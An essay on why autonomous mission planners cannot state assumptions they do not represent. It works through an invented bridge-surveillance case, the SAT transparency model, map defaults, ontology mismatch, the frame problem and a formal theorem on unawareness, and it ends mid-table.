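# Assumptions an autonomous system cannot state because it does not know it holds them

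## What does a machine tell its operator when it previews a plan?

In an uncrewed team, one person at a control station supervises a group of aircraft, ground vehicles or boats with nobody aboard. The operator seldom steers them. He or she sets a goal, planning software works out which vehicle goes where and when, and the interface shows a plan preview for approval before anything moves. The preview includes the plan, the reasons for it and the conditions it relies on, so the operator can catch a misreading while it is still easy to correct.

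Software can display only information it holds in some form, and a plan can fail because of something the software does not hold. A map may be out of date. The programmers may have defined a word more narrowly than the commander uses it, or given the software no way to record a fact that turns out to matter. In each case, the plan on the screen may still look sensible to the operator.

### Intent and the backbrief

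Armies faced a version of this problem long before they had planning software, because no order can cover everything. The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019) bases its doctrine on that fact. Enemies behave unexpectedly, routes become impassable, and units use supplies at rates nobody planned for. Commanders therefore focus on the purpose of an operation and the coordination it needs, and leave the method to subordinates. They issue a statement of what they want to achieve and why, called the commander's intent. A subordinate who understands it can depart from an order that no longer makes sense and still serve its purpose. The Army's historical model is Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, who wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders and leave tactical detail to subordinates.

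This freedom makes the subordinate's plan harder to check, because most of it is not in the order. The commander cannot compare the two line by line and has to hear the plan explained. Subordinates do this in a backbrief, which the U.S. Army field manual *FM 6-0* (2014) defines as a briefing in which they review for the commander how they intend to accomplish their mission. They give a backbrief after they have had time to plan, and a confirmation brief earlier, immediately after the order. In *8-23 Brief Purpose*, training material from Marine Corps University, a commander says he learns from a confirmation brief how subordinates understand his intent, and that he and his staff can spot gaps in the plan and discrepancies between his plan and theirs.

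An older Army text, *Backbriefs*, uses that name for both occasions. Fire support officers, who plan artillery and other supporting fire, first repeat to the commander what he wants them to do and why. Later, with the plan complete, they explain how they will do it, ideally while overlooking the ground where it will happen. *Backbriefs* warns that these briefings expose fewer problems than a hands-on rehearsal does, and criticizes the many task forces that hold no other kind of rehearsal. Human subordinates also misread intent, and a fluent explanation can hide the mistake.

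*Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution* (Marshall, 2011) quotes U.S. joint military doctrine, which separates facts from assumptions. A fact is information known to be true, such as the verified location of a unit. An assumption is a supposition about the present or the future that planners treat as true because they lack the facts. The doctrine also requires an assumption to be logical, realistic and essential for planning to continue, according to *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War* in Small Wars Journal. Army order formats include a separate paragraph for assumptions. For instance, the engineers' annex in *FM 6-0* has a line for engineering assumptions.

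The scheme depends on somebody sorting each item into facts or assumptions before anyone writes the paragraph. Anything sorted as a fact never reaches the list, even if it is wrong, and neither does anything that nobody thought of.

### Plan previews and the SAT model

Goal-based interfaces put the operator of an uncrewed team in much the same position as that commander. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) describes one such project, IMPACT, a U.S. Department of Defense effort to let a single operator supervise many different vehicles. The operator calls a "play", a template for a common manoeuvre such as reconnaissance of a route, often with a short spoken command. The system may also suggest a play. Planning algorithms then fill in the details, and the operator decides whether to use the result. In another prototype, FLEX-IT, a proposed path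 appears on the map as a dashed line and turns solid once the operator confirms it. Because the plan is much more detailed than the command, most of what the operator needs to check was not in the order, as with the human subordinate.

Chen and colleagues, most of them at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model to describe what an interface should show its operator. They define agent transparency as an interface's ability to let an operator understand an intelligent agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. The term "agent" covers both robots and planning software. They based the model on the engineer Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. The SAT model turns these three steps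 into three levels of information that a display can supply.

**Level 1** covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. A preview at this level can be as short as "Change to convoy path recommended", an example from a convoy experiment that Bhaskara (2017) cites in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, a review for the Australian defence department. Level 1 will expose a gross misreading, such as a route to the wrong bridge, but it leaves most assumptions implicit. A line across a map, for example, implies that the way is open but does not list that as a condition. The IMPACT design includes some inputs at this level, including maps, weather reports and threat conditions, so that operators can compare them with what they know.

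**Level 2** adds the reasoning and constraints behind the plan: fuel, terrain, vehicle capabilities, and trade-offs between alternatives. In the convoy experiment, the added reason was dense fog in the area. In a display that Chen and colleagues borrow from the designers Kilgore and Voshell, the size of each icon shows how soon the vehicle can reach the target, and its opacity shows how well the vehicle's equipment suits the task. An operator can see at a glance why the software did not choose the nearest vehicle.

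Most of what a commander would call the plan's assumptions should appear at this level, where the operator can challenge them. A later paper, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018), describes a hypothetical agent that reports having planned around constraints x, y and z. The operator has read an intelligence report that the agent cannot access, sees that z does not matter, and instructs the agent to drop it. This example is a good case for transparency, but the operator only has to reject a constraint already shown on the screen. Catching a missing constraint is harder because the operator has to think of it unprompted.

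The Autonomous Squad Member, one of the Army laboratory's projects, is a small ground robot that carries supplies for infantry. Chen and colleagues wanted its interface to report missing information too. The interface should notify the operator if the robot needs to cross an area and has no data on where it could shelter from enemy fire. A blue icon with a cell tower marks a need for more information about signal strength. These warnings work because the software already has a place for the missing information and that place is empty, so a robot whose software had no such place would give no warning.

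**Level 3** covers predictions: the expected outcome, the likelihood of success, the uncertainty in both, and the agent's known limitations. A preview at this level can include an explicit assumption, which the operator can then dispute. In one experiment in Bhaskara's review, the agent reported that it was uncertain how long a search would take, then added, "The agent assumes that the man will be found quickly." Level 3 can also reveal outdated inputs. Chen and colleagues give the example of a weather report so old that some of the planned options no longer hold, and suggest a list that colours each factor by its reliability. All of these uncertainties concern quantities that the software already tracks, such as search time or weather.

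Chen and colleagues allow that an operator under time pressure may need only two of the three levels, the proposed action (level 1) and the projected outcome (level 3). That is reasonable for a quick decision, but it leaves out level 2, which includes the constraints. Experimenters have since tested how much each level helps people decide, with mixed results.

### The bridge and the camp

An invented case shows the limits of the levels. A commander orders four uncrewed aircraft to watch a bridge until 0600 and not to fly over a nearby camp. The planning software divides the hours among the aircraft and displays a preview. The preview shows that each route stays outside the camp boundary. It also lists the fuel reserve each aircraft should keep, the wind the plan allows for, and the radio link the aircraft need. The operator checks the wind against the latest forecast, the fuel against the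 rule for reserves, and the routes against the order. Everything agrees, so the operator approves the plan.

Three things are missing from that preview:

- The record of the camp boundary is a month old. If the camp has grown since, a route that clears the line on the map may pass straight over tents.
- In the software, "observation" means that the camera covers the bridge deck. People could cross the river underneath the bridge all night while the coverage figure stays perfect.
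- The software has no notion that people can hear aircraft. If the commander put the camp off limits so as not to alarm or alert the people in it, an aircraft circling just outside the boundary obeys the order and defeats its purpose.

A *stated assumption* is a condition that the system represents as possibly false and shows to the operator. The wind in this example is one, because the software allows that the wind may differ from the value it used, and the preview displays that value. The fuel reserve and the radio link are also stated assumptions.

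The plan assumes that the camp still ends where the record puts it. This is a *tacit assumption* because the plan's success depends on it, but the system does not represent it as something that could be false. The plan also tacitly assumes that watching the deck is enough and that an aircraft outside the boundary does not disturb the camp. Whether an assumption is tacit depends on the software's design. A cruder planner that calculated every flight time for still air would also have tacitly assumed that there was no wind.

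Showing the boundary on the screen does not reveal the assumption behind it. The boundary was entered as what joint doctrine calls a fact, and the software contains no condition under which it would be wrong. The operator therefore sees the line without the qualification "provided the camp has not moved".

A *clean preview* is one in which the operator finds nothing wrong, as with the bridge preview. A plan with a hidden fault can still produce a clean preview.

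### What a better display can fix

Some previews omit information that the system already has and could display. Suppose the planner stores the hour at which forecasters issued the wind figure, but the interface leaves it out. A designer can add it in an afternoon. The software also holds, from the start, the fallback route that an aircraft will follow if it loses its radio link, and a preview could draw that route before launch. These additions take up screen space and the operator's attention. Chen and colleagues expect operators' workload to rise as a display carries more information, which is why they want the information shown graphically.

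The noise of the aircraft is a different kind of omission. Nothing in the planner corresponds to it, so rearranging the screen will not reveal it. A practical way to tell the two kinds apart is to ask what an engineer would have to change. If changing the interface is enough, the system represents the condition but does not display it. If the planner needs a new variable, rule or category, the system does not represent the condition, and a more transparent display of the same planner will still leave it out.

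The other two gaps in the bridge example are closer to what a preview could reveal. If the boundary had come with a date, the interface could print it and the operator might ask about it. But the planner has only a set of coordinates, so somebody must first supply the date and then write a rule that boundaries can become outdated. The software does contain its own definition of "observation", which a preview could print as "bridge deck in camera view until 0600", and some operators would object at once. However, nothing marks that definition as doubtful, because the software has no other meaning to compare it with. A designer would have to suspect the problem beforehand, or print every definition the software uses and hope the operator reads far enough to find the one that matters.

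Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues expanded the SAT model so that the operator can also correct the agent's understanding or supply information that the agent "is not aware of". They suggest a chat box as one near-term addition to an experimental planning display. This would help the operator in the bridge example correct the boundary, because new coordinates can replace the old ones. It would help less if the operator typed that the people in the camp will hear the aircraft, because the planner has no way to represent that. The operator could translate the remark into terms the planner does have by moving the boundary out a kilometre. That would probably keep the camp quiet that night, but it would not help a farmhouse on the other bank, where nobody has drawn a boundary.

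## What kinds of assumption never reach the list?

The bridge preview has three different kinds of gap. The camp boundary is an implicit default, an old value in the software's data. "Observation" is an ontology mismatch, because the software defines the word too narrowly. The sound of the aircraft is unmodelled context, because the software has no representation of it. Each gap needs a different repair, and different people are in a position to notice it.

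### Implicit defaults

An *implicit default* is a tacit assumption that comes from a value, rule or record the software uses without checking it. Most are ordinary engineering choices. A planner needs to know the vehicle's size, for example, so somebody has to choose a value before the first mission. Nav2's *Costmap 2D*, the documentation for the map component of an open-source robot navigation package, lists about two dozen settings with their defaults. If an engineer enters neither an outline nor a radius, the software treats the robot as a circle with a radius of 10 centimetres. If the real robot is twice as wide, the planner may route it through gaps that are too narrow, and a collision check that uses the same radius will not catch the error.

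A preview leaves out a figure like the vehicle's radius because the planner never tests it. The radius, unlike the wind, has only one value, which the software uses to test everything else.

Units work in a similar way. A file often stores an altitude only as a number, such as 60. If the data owner meant feet and the programmer assumed metres, the preview prints "60 m", and the programmer's assumption looks to the operator like a measurement. The camp boundary involves a similar default, because the planner treats any stored coordinates as the camp's current position.

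The most far-reaching default is the *closed-world assumption*, under which software treats any statement that it cannot find in its records, or derive from them, as false. This works well for an airline's timetable because the airline enters all its flights. If the timetable shows no flight from Oslo to Lima, there is none. Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, listed two further database assumptions: the things in the database are the only things that exist, and things with different names are different things. In the bridge example, the software would therefore treat an unrecorded second camp as nonexistent. If two agencies had filed the same camp under different names, the software would count two camps, and the no-fly rule might apply only to the record with the older, smaller boundary.

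### From a missing record to "no obstacle"

Suppose somebody has put up a radio mast by the river, on a strip of ground that no survey covers. If the aircraft planner uses a grid map of the kind Nav2 builds, the preview can end up reporting a clear route through the mast:

1. The map software divides the area into cells, each of which can be occupied, free or unknown. The strip with the mast starts as unknown.
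2. A setting called "track_unknown_space" controls what happens to unknown cells. Its default value is false, which means that the software treats them as free.
3. The planner searches for the cheapest route. Free cells cost little, so the route runs straight through the mast.
4. The collision check looks up every cell on the route, counts the occupied ones and gets zero.
5. The interface turns that zero into "Route clear of obstacles".

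Steps 3 to 5 use the map correctly, but after step 2 the map holds the same value for ground where surveyors found nothing and ground where nobody looked. The operator sees the same line on the screen in both cases. A better display of the finished plan cannot show the difference, because the software discarded it before the planner ran.

Treating unknown cells as free by default lets a robot explore an unfamiliar building, where it could not move if every unknown cell blocked its way. The robot's sensors can detect many obstacles as it approaches, but a fast aircraft with its camera pointed at a bridge is less likely to detect them in time.

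An engineer can also choose a cautious setting that has no effect. The ROS Wiki, which documents a widely used robotics framework, describes a planner with a setting for whether routes may cross unknown space. If an engineer forbids this but doesn't also change the setting in the map layer, that layer converts unknown cells to free ones before the planner receives them, and the planner routes through them. A preview could then copy "avoids unknown ground" from the planner's settings above a route that crosses unknown ground. In the ROS source code for another planner, unknown space can count as "lethal", "expensive" or "free". An operator would understand those options at once, but they are in a configuration file.

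Reading the map would not reveal the assumption, because a map is closed-world only when the reasoning that uses it treats its contents as complete (*Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, 2026). In *ClosureBench*, Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026) built logic problems around this distinction. They give a language model the same facts, rule and question several times, changing only the lines that specify which kinds of record are complete. In the example they print, the right answer is "unknown" when no kind of record is complete. When the records are complete, a statement that is neither recorded nor derivable is false. A plan preview shows the operator the facts but usually not which kinds of record the system treats as complete.

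### Ontology mismatch

An *ontology mismatch* is a difference between the categories the system reasons with and those the commander's words refer to. To the commander, "observe the bridge" meant finding out who crosses the river there. Keeping the deck in camera view achieves this on most nights, and fails only when somebody crosses underneath.

The mismatch is between a word and the quantity the software calculates for it. A preview in the commander's own words makes this harder to spot. The software converts "observation" into deck coverage, plans with deck coverage, and converts the result back into "observation" for display. The display would show the same word whatever definition the software had used. The operator reads "Bridge under observation until 0600", recognises the order and approves it.

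Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, reviewed more than 100 papers on robot learning and argued that many failures come from this kind of difference. They write φ_H for the person's representation of a task and φ_R for the robot's. Each one turns a series of observations into the quantities that matter for the task. A person's corrections and demonstrations depend on φ_H, but the robot's software interprets them as if they depended on φ_R. Bobu and colleagues measure the agreement between the two as

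ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = − min_F Σ_s ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(Φ_R)

Here s is a possible course of events, and o_R and o_H are what the robot and the person observe of it. F is the best linear translation from the robot's quantities into the person's, so the first term is the error that remains after translation. The second term penalises the robot's representation for its size, because irrelevant quantities can lead a learning system to false correlations. The designer chooses the weight λ.

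A calculation over 100 hypothetical nights at the bridge shows how a mismatch in the first term can escape notice. The camera covers the deck throughout, so the software's figure is 1 every night. The commander's figure is 1 on the 99 nights when everyone crosses on the deck, and 0 on the night when people cross underneath. The best translation gives 0.99 for every night, with an average squared error of about 0.01. If engineers test only on the 99 ordinary nights, the error is exactly zero. A cleverer translation would not help, because the software's figure is the same every night.

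Bobu and colleagues conclude that designers should not expect the two representations to match naturally. They rate hand-written lists of features as highly interpretable but consider it impossible to list in advance everything a person may care about. An operator may therefore understand every feature on a display that leaves out the important one. Better features do help. In one comparison they review, features that people had taught a robot one at a time produced a third as much error as raw sensor data, although this advantage largely vanished when the learned features were noisy.

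*GRAIL* (2026) describes an agent that played the video game Kangaroo using concepts whose meaning it had to learn, such as "left of ladder". The agent scored reasonably well, yet "left of ladder" became active for a ladder on a different platform. A preview of its plan would therefore use the expected term but refer to the wrong ladder. "On ladder" was biased towards the top platform, probably because reaching the top earned a disproportionate reward. These are selected examples with no error rate, but they show that good results do not guarantee correct concepts.

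Correcting one mistake can also leave a definition too narrow. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), researchers at MIT and New York University give the example of a robot carrying coffee whose user tells it not to spill any on a laptop. If the robot adds only "laptop" to the things it avoids, it could still carry coffee over a phone, although the user meant electronics in general. The researchers built a system in which a language model can add features, broaden them or remove them. In simulated tests where the only fault was an overly narrow feature, it scored 0.91 on a scale from 0 (the worst route) to 1 (the best), while a method that could only add features scored 0.59. However, the 12 people who tried the system saw the robot's route next to the correct one before typing each correction, whereas the bridge operator has no correct plan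 to compare with.

### Unmodelled context

*Unmodelled context* is a fact that matters to the task but that the system has no variable or concept for, such as the noise of the aircraft in the bridge example. No line of code contains the assumption, so the preview cannot print it.

A missing variable is a different problem from a wrong value. If the wind is 30 knots and the planner has 10, the plan may fail, but somebody can correct the number, and the correction can change the plan. Now suppose the camp fills with families overnight while its boundary stays the same. The planner has variables for wind, fuel and boundary, among others, but none for the number of people sleeping there, so even an accurate count would not change the plan. The operator would see the same preview whether the camp was empty or crowded.

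Formal definitions can have the same limit. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) study how to check the assumptions behind a safety proof while the system runs. They define an assumption as a restriction A ⊆ X × F_d × F_m, where X is the set of system states, F_d the possible models of its motion and F_m the possible models of its sensors. They also require the model and the real system to have the same states. An engineer can easily express "the aircraft starts within this area" in these terms, but not "nobody in the camp wakes up", unless they have already made waking part of the state. Some omissions would still be detectable, since ice on the wings makes an aircraft move differently from what the models predict, but people waking in a camp do not affect the flight.

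Some planners can now add concepts to their own models. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) describes a planner that uses a language model to propose missing concepts and evaluate them against sensor data. The method requires the task instructions to contain those concepts already. An order not to wake the people in the camp might therefore give such a planner a starting point, but an order not to fly over the camp would not. Stating the reason for an order can matter as much for a machine as for a subordinate.

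### Parts built on different assumptions

An uncrewed team usually combines software from several sources, and an assumption that is true inside one component may be false once another joins it. The ROS planner and its map layer are a small example. Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995) described a much larger one in *Architectural Mismatch*. At Carnegie Mellon University, they set out to build software design tools from four existing packages: a database, a graphical interface toolkit, and two mechanisms for communication between programs. Other projects had used all four successfully, and the researchers had the source code. They estimated six months and one person-year of work, but the first prototype took two years and nearly five person-years. It was huge and so slow that saving a simple diagram took several minutes at first.

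Garlan and colleagues blamed almost all of this on conflicting assumptions. Three of the packages had their own main loops for handling events, which were incompatible. The database treated simultaneous work by two tools as a conflict and used locks to prevent it, but the new tools needed to cooperate. Other conflicts concerned the form of the data programs exchanged and the order in which engineers had to build the pieces. The packages had seemed to work in initial tests, and the trouble appeared when the team combined them.

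The packages' programmers had not documented these assumptions, and Garlan and colleagues thought that engineers lacked even the vocabulary to do so. Their evidence is a single project that they ran and diagnosed themselves, and an optimistic schedule may explain part of the overrun. But in a follow-up, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (2009) still considered architectural documentation poor, although standard notations now existed. They also warned about systems that change their configuration while running. In the bridge example, an aircraft from another manufacturer might join the team at midnight. If its autopilot measures altitude from the take-off point and the others measure it from sea level, two aircraft can both report 300 metres while flying at different heights.

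Research papers on such machines also leave gaps. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) surveyed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, such as a proof that a vehicle stays within a safe area. They say a guarantee about a model carries over to the real machine only if the assumptions connecting the two are true. For example, "the route stays outside the camp" is a guarantee about the map, and it applies to the tents only if the map still matches the camp.

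Li and colleagues labelled each assumption by subject, sometimes with several labels. Assumptions about the mathematical model accounted for 53.8% of the labels, and those about sensing and perception for only 8.5%. Many papers with safety guarantees did not specify how well the sensors had to work, although a missed obstacle could invalidate the guarantee. Assumptions about neural networks were also rare, even though these systems often use them.

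Li and colleagues acknowledge that authors may omit conditions to save space. Their survey also excluded research on human interaction, so its low count for assumptions about human behaviour is hard to interpret. More fundamentally, they could extract only what authors had written or what a careful reader could infer from the text, so the 423 assumptions they list would not include any that neither had thought of.

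### Who knew?

An assumption can belong to more than one kind. The camp boundary is an implicit default because the planner treats an old record as current, but the planner also has no variable for the record's age, so the age is unmodelled context. If the record were displayed with a date and an expiry rule, the assumption would become a stated one. The narrow definition of "observation" also depends on a missing variable, the traffic beneath the bridge.

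In many cases somebody did know about the assumption or could easily have checked it, but that person was not at the control station.

| Tacit assumption | Kind | Who was in a position to know |
|---|---|---|
| The camp still ends where the record puts it | Implicit default | The data owner, who knows the date of the survey |
| Unsurveyed ground has no obstacles | Implicit default | The designer, who chose or accepted the setting |
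| A view of the deck shows every crossing | Ontology mismatch | The designer knows the definition and the commander knows the purpose |
| Aircraft outside the boundary do not disturb the camp | Unmodelled context | The commander, as the user who knows why the camp is off limits |
| The valley walls do not carry engine noise into the camp | Unmodelled context | Probably nobody |

The data owner and the designer can answer a direct question about the survey date or the map setting. Uncovering the definition of "observation" takes a conversation, because the designer has no reason to doubt it and the commander has no reason to ask about it. Nobody on the team has considered the valley walls, so asking each person what they know would probably not bring up the walls.

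## Why can a system not list everything it takes for granted?

Nobody on the bridge team has thought about the valley walls, and a designer could not uncover that assumption by instructing the planner to print everything its plan takes for granted before every mission. The list would never end, because an action in the real world depends on more conditions than anyone can write down. The planner also cannot identify the conditions that its own model omits. Computer scientists have worked on the length of the list since the 1960s. Economists and logicians have studied the problem of self-knowledge since the 1980s, often considering people who sign contracts without foreseeing what could go wrong.

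### Conditions without end

*Circumscription*, a 1980 paper by the computer scientist John McCarthy, describes the *qualification problem*, which is that nobody can list all the conditions an action needs to work. His example is crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. The boat must not leak or be chained up, the river must not be frozen, and a reader can always think of another condition. If a programmer writes conditions like these into the rule for using a boat, the rule becomes almost useless, because the program has to establish each one before it can conclude that anyone will get across.

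McCarthy's remedy, *circumscription*, lets a program jump to the conclusion that the objects it can show to have some property are the only ones that have it. He illustrated it with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. A solver could object that the travellers might walk to a bridge or call a helicopter, since the puzzle doesn't mention or forbid either. Circumscription lets a program conclude that there is no bridge or helicopter. The same reasoning might seem to rule out oars, so McCarthy starts from the common knowledge that a boat can be used to cross a river unless something is wrong with it or something else prevents its use. Nothing in the puzzle implies such an obstacle, so the program conjectures that the boat can be used.

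This resembles the closed-world assumption in databases, extended to whatever could interfere with a plan. McCarthy called the results conjectures that the program's facts include all the relevant ones, and noted that a cautious program might look for more facts before carrying out its plan. A planner built this way could print "assumes that no other facts are relevant" above its plan, but that line would be equally accurate above every plan the software ever made, and it would not alert anyone to the valley walls.

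The *frame problem*, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, concerns what an action leaves unchanged. Given the fact that a robot moved the red block, a program that reasons in formal logic cannot infer that the blue block is still in its old place unless the programmer has added a statement to that effect. A planner with 20 actions and 100 facts has 2,000 action-fact pairs, and most of them need such a statement.

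Programmers usually avoid this work with one general rule, that a fact stays true until something in the model changes it. The rule works well for the blocks. In the bridge planner, it correctly implies that launching an aircraft does not move the camp. But it also makes the planner treat last month's camp boundary as current tonight, because the model has no event in which families arrive and put up tents. The rule saves the programmer from writing 2,000 statements, and the planner applies it as an implicit default to every record it holds.

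### Lehman's uncertainty principle

The software engineer Meir Lehman made a similar argument about whole programs. He separated programs that only have to match a written specification from those that solve a problem in the real world, which he called "E-type". A sorting routine can belong to the first group, while a mission planner belongs to the second. In Lehman and Ramil (2003), in *Software Evolution*, the argument runs as follows:

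1. The part of the world in which a program operates has an unbounded number of properties.
2. People with limited time build the program, so it deals with a limited number of them.
3. Each property left out brings at least one assumption with it, for example that the property does not matter.
4. The program therefore reflects "an unbounded number of assumptions", some of which its developers made knowingly and some of which they did not.

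A further conclusion, Lehman's *principle of software uncertainty*, is that the behaviour of such programs is "inherently uncertain, cannot be guaranteed to be acceptable", in the wording of Lehman and Ramil's *An Approach to a Theory of Software Evolution*. A fuller version adds that nobody can know precisely where the uncertainty lies. A large part of the reason is that the outside world changes. A specification that omits a property assumes that the property doesn't matter, which may be true when the program goes into service and false later. A programmer who stored years as two digits in 1970 made an assumption that held for three decades.

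Lehman and Ramil presented this as an informal demonstration and left the formal proof for later. They also used "unbounded" and "uncountable" as if they meant the same thing, and the number of assumptions depends heavily on what one counts. They would count the bridge planner as assuming that the colour of the tents does not matter, which is true and harmless. A planner could print the ten assumptions that matter most even if there were endless harmless ones, but choosing those ten is difficult because software can rank only the conditions it represents.

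Lehman and Ramil also reported that in every failed software system they had recently examined, the underlying cause was an implied assumption that was wrong from the start or became wrong later. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since almost any failure can be blamed afterwards on a false assumption. They concluded that people should keep control of critical real-time decisions in weapon systems, because software cannot tolerate a misfit that its programmers did not foresee.

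### Knowledge as a set of states

Being unaware of a condition differs from being uncertain about it. In the survey *Unawareness*, Schipper (2014) compares three situations. Under risk, a person can list the relevant possibilities and give each a probability. Under ambiguity, the person can list them but struggles to assign probabilities. Under unawareness, the person cannot list them all. The bridge planner, for example, is uncertain about the wind but unaware of engine noise.

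The best-known formal result about unawareness is a theorem in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998). The paper begins with a man who is having a house built and does not foresee that city regulations will forbid the driveway where he wants it, as happened to the economist Oliver Hart. The man does not know that the regulations will block the driveway, and it would be absurd to say he knows that he doesn't know, because the question has never occurred to him.

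Economists usually represent knowledge with a set of *states*, written Ω. Each state is a complete description of one way the world might be. An *event* is a set of states, so "there is an intruder" is the set of all states that contain an intruder. For each true state ω, the model gives a set P(ω) of the states the person then considers possible. The person knows an event E if every state he or she considers possible lies inside E. K(E) stands for the set of all states in which the person knows E:

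K(E) = {ω : P(ω) ⊆ E}

Dekel and colleagues apply this to a story about Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson. One night the dog does not bark and the cat does not howl. Watson draws no conclusion from the silence, but Holmes infers that nobody came, since the dog would have barked at a man and the cat would have howled at a strange dog.

| True state | What happens | States Watson considers possible |
|---|---|---|
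| a: a human intruder | The dog barks | a |
| b: a dog intruder | The cat howls | b |
| c: no intruder | Silence | a, b, c |

In state c, Watson seems unaware that the dog would have barked at a man. The model appears to capture this, as a short calculation shows. The symbol ¬ means "all the other states".

1. Watson knows that there is a human intruder only in state a, so K({a}) = {a}.
2. He therefore does not know it in states b and c, so ¬K({a}) = {b, c}.
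3. In state b he considers only b possible, so he knows that the true state is b or c. In state c he does not know this, because he considers a possible too. So he knows that he doesn't know about a human intruder only in state b: K¬K({a}) = {b}.
4. In states a and c, then, he does not know that he doesn't know.

State c is the only state in which Watson does not know {a} and does not know that he doesn't know it. It also meets every higher-level condition, such as not knowing that he doesn't know that he doesn't know. A natural definition of U({a}), the set of states in which Watson is unaware of a human intruder, is therefore {c}.

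The same definition causes trouble when it is applied to Watson's unawareness itself. The event "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" is {c}. Watson never knows that the true state is c, because even in c he considers the other two states possible. The event "Watson does not know {c}" therefore includes every state, and he always knows such an event. So he always knows that he doesn't know {c}, which means he is not unaware of {c}. In state c of the model, Watson is therefore unaware of a human intruder but aware of the possibility that he is unaware of one.

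### The 1998 theorem

Dekel and colleagues proved that no cleverer definition of U would escape this kind of trouble. They did not define unawareness at all. They let U(E) be any assignment of states that satisfies three axioms:

- **Plausibility:** an agent unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E).
- **KU introspection:** the agent never knows that it is unaware of a specific event E. In symbols, K(U(E)) = ∅, where ∅ is the set with no states in it.
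- **AU introspection:** an agent unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).

KU introspection says that an agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular thing, E. Suppose an agent did know this. Then it would be unaware of E, since nobody can know something false. But to know this, the agent must have E in mind, which makes it aware of E. It cannot be both unaware and aware of E, so it never has such knowledge.

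The theorem also assumes *necessitation*, which means that the agent knows every tautology, a statement true in every state, such as "either it is raining or it is not." In symbols, K(Ω) = Ω. The proof supposes that the agent is unaware of some event E.

1. By AU introspection, the agent is unaware of being unaware of E. So U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).
2. Plausibility applies to any event, including the event U(E). The agent therefore does not know that it does not know that it is unaware of E. So U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))).
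3. By KU introspection, the agent never knows that it is unaware of E. "The agent does not know that it is unaware of E" is thus true in every state, and ¬K(U(E)) = Ω.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together imply that the agent fails to know something that is true in every state. So U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω).
5. By necessitation, the agent knows everything that is true in every state, so ¬K(Ω) is empty.

U(E) is therefore also empty, so there is no event that the agent is unaware of. Necessitation holds in any model that uses a set P(ω) of states the agent considers possible, because P(ω) always lies inside Ω.

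Weakening necessitation does not help much. If the agent only has to know the consequences of what it knows, so that knowing E means knowing any larger event that contains E, then an agent unaware of even one event knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues found a small model that satisfies their three axioms without either assumption, but in it the agent can be aware of a statement and still not know that the statement implies itself. When they ruled that out too, an agent unaware of even one event was unaware of every event.

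### A planner with a fixed set of states

Planning software often represents uncertainty by assigning probabilities to a fixed set of states. Suppose the bridge planner allows for three wind strengths and a radio link that either works or fails. That makes six states, and their probabilities add up to 1. If the plan succeeds in states with a total probability of 0.97, the preview shows "97% likely to succeed".

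Schipper points out that necessitation holds for probabilistic beliefs as well as for knowledge. The planner is always certain that one of its six states is the true one, because it can assign probability only to those six. Even a tiny probability is a judgement about a state already in the model, so none of the six numbers can represent a possibility outside it.

The 3% chance of failure therefore covers only wind and radio trouble. Suppose that on one night in ten the sound of the aircraft alarms the camp and ruins the mission, regardless of wind and radio. The true chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.97, or about 87%, but the preview still shows 97%. If an engineer adds a variable for noise, the model has twelve states and the planner can represent uncertainty about noise, but it still assigns no probability to anything outside those twelve states.

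Dekel and colleagues showed that, at least under their axioms, this kind of model cannot represent the planner's own unawareness. The theorem does not prove that such a planner is aware of everything, since an engineer can see that the software has no variable for noise.

### Do the axioms have to hold everywhere?

Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, gives up necessitation, arguing that no agent with genuine unawareness can satisfy it. Watson is a counterexample, because he satisfies necessitation and is unaware of {a} by Rathke's own definition. One can still choose to drop necessitation, and Rathke offers a revised rule under which an agent does not know Ω in any state where it is unaware of something. A serious drawback is that Watson, who knew only Ω in state c, knows nothing there under the revised rule.

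*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (Fritz and Lederman, 2015) makes a stronger objection. The proof applies the three axioms in every state of the model, but some states are there only to describe what the agent considers possible. For example, an economist modeling rational people who suspect each other of being irrational has to include states in which people are irrational, even though the economist doesn't predict that anyone will be. Fritz and Lederman argue that the axioms about unawareness should likewise hold in the states that represent real situations, but may fail in the others.

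They prove that this is enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion. One of their models has four states. In each state, the agent can draw only some distinctions, and it is aware of an event only if the event consists of whole groups from the last column.

| True state | States the agent considers possible | Groups the agent can distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | {1}, {2, 3, 4} |
| 2 | 2 | {1}, {2}, {3, 4} |
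| 3 | 3 | {1}, {3}, {2, 4} |
| 4 | 4 | {1}, {4}, {2, 3} |

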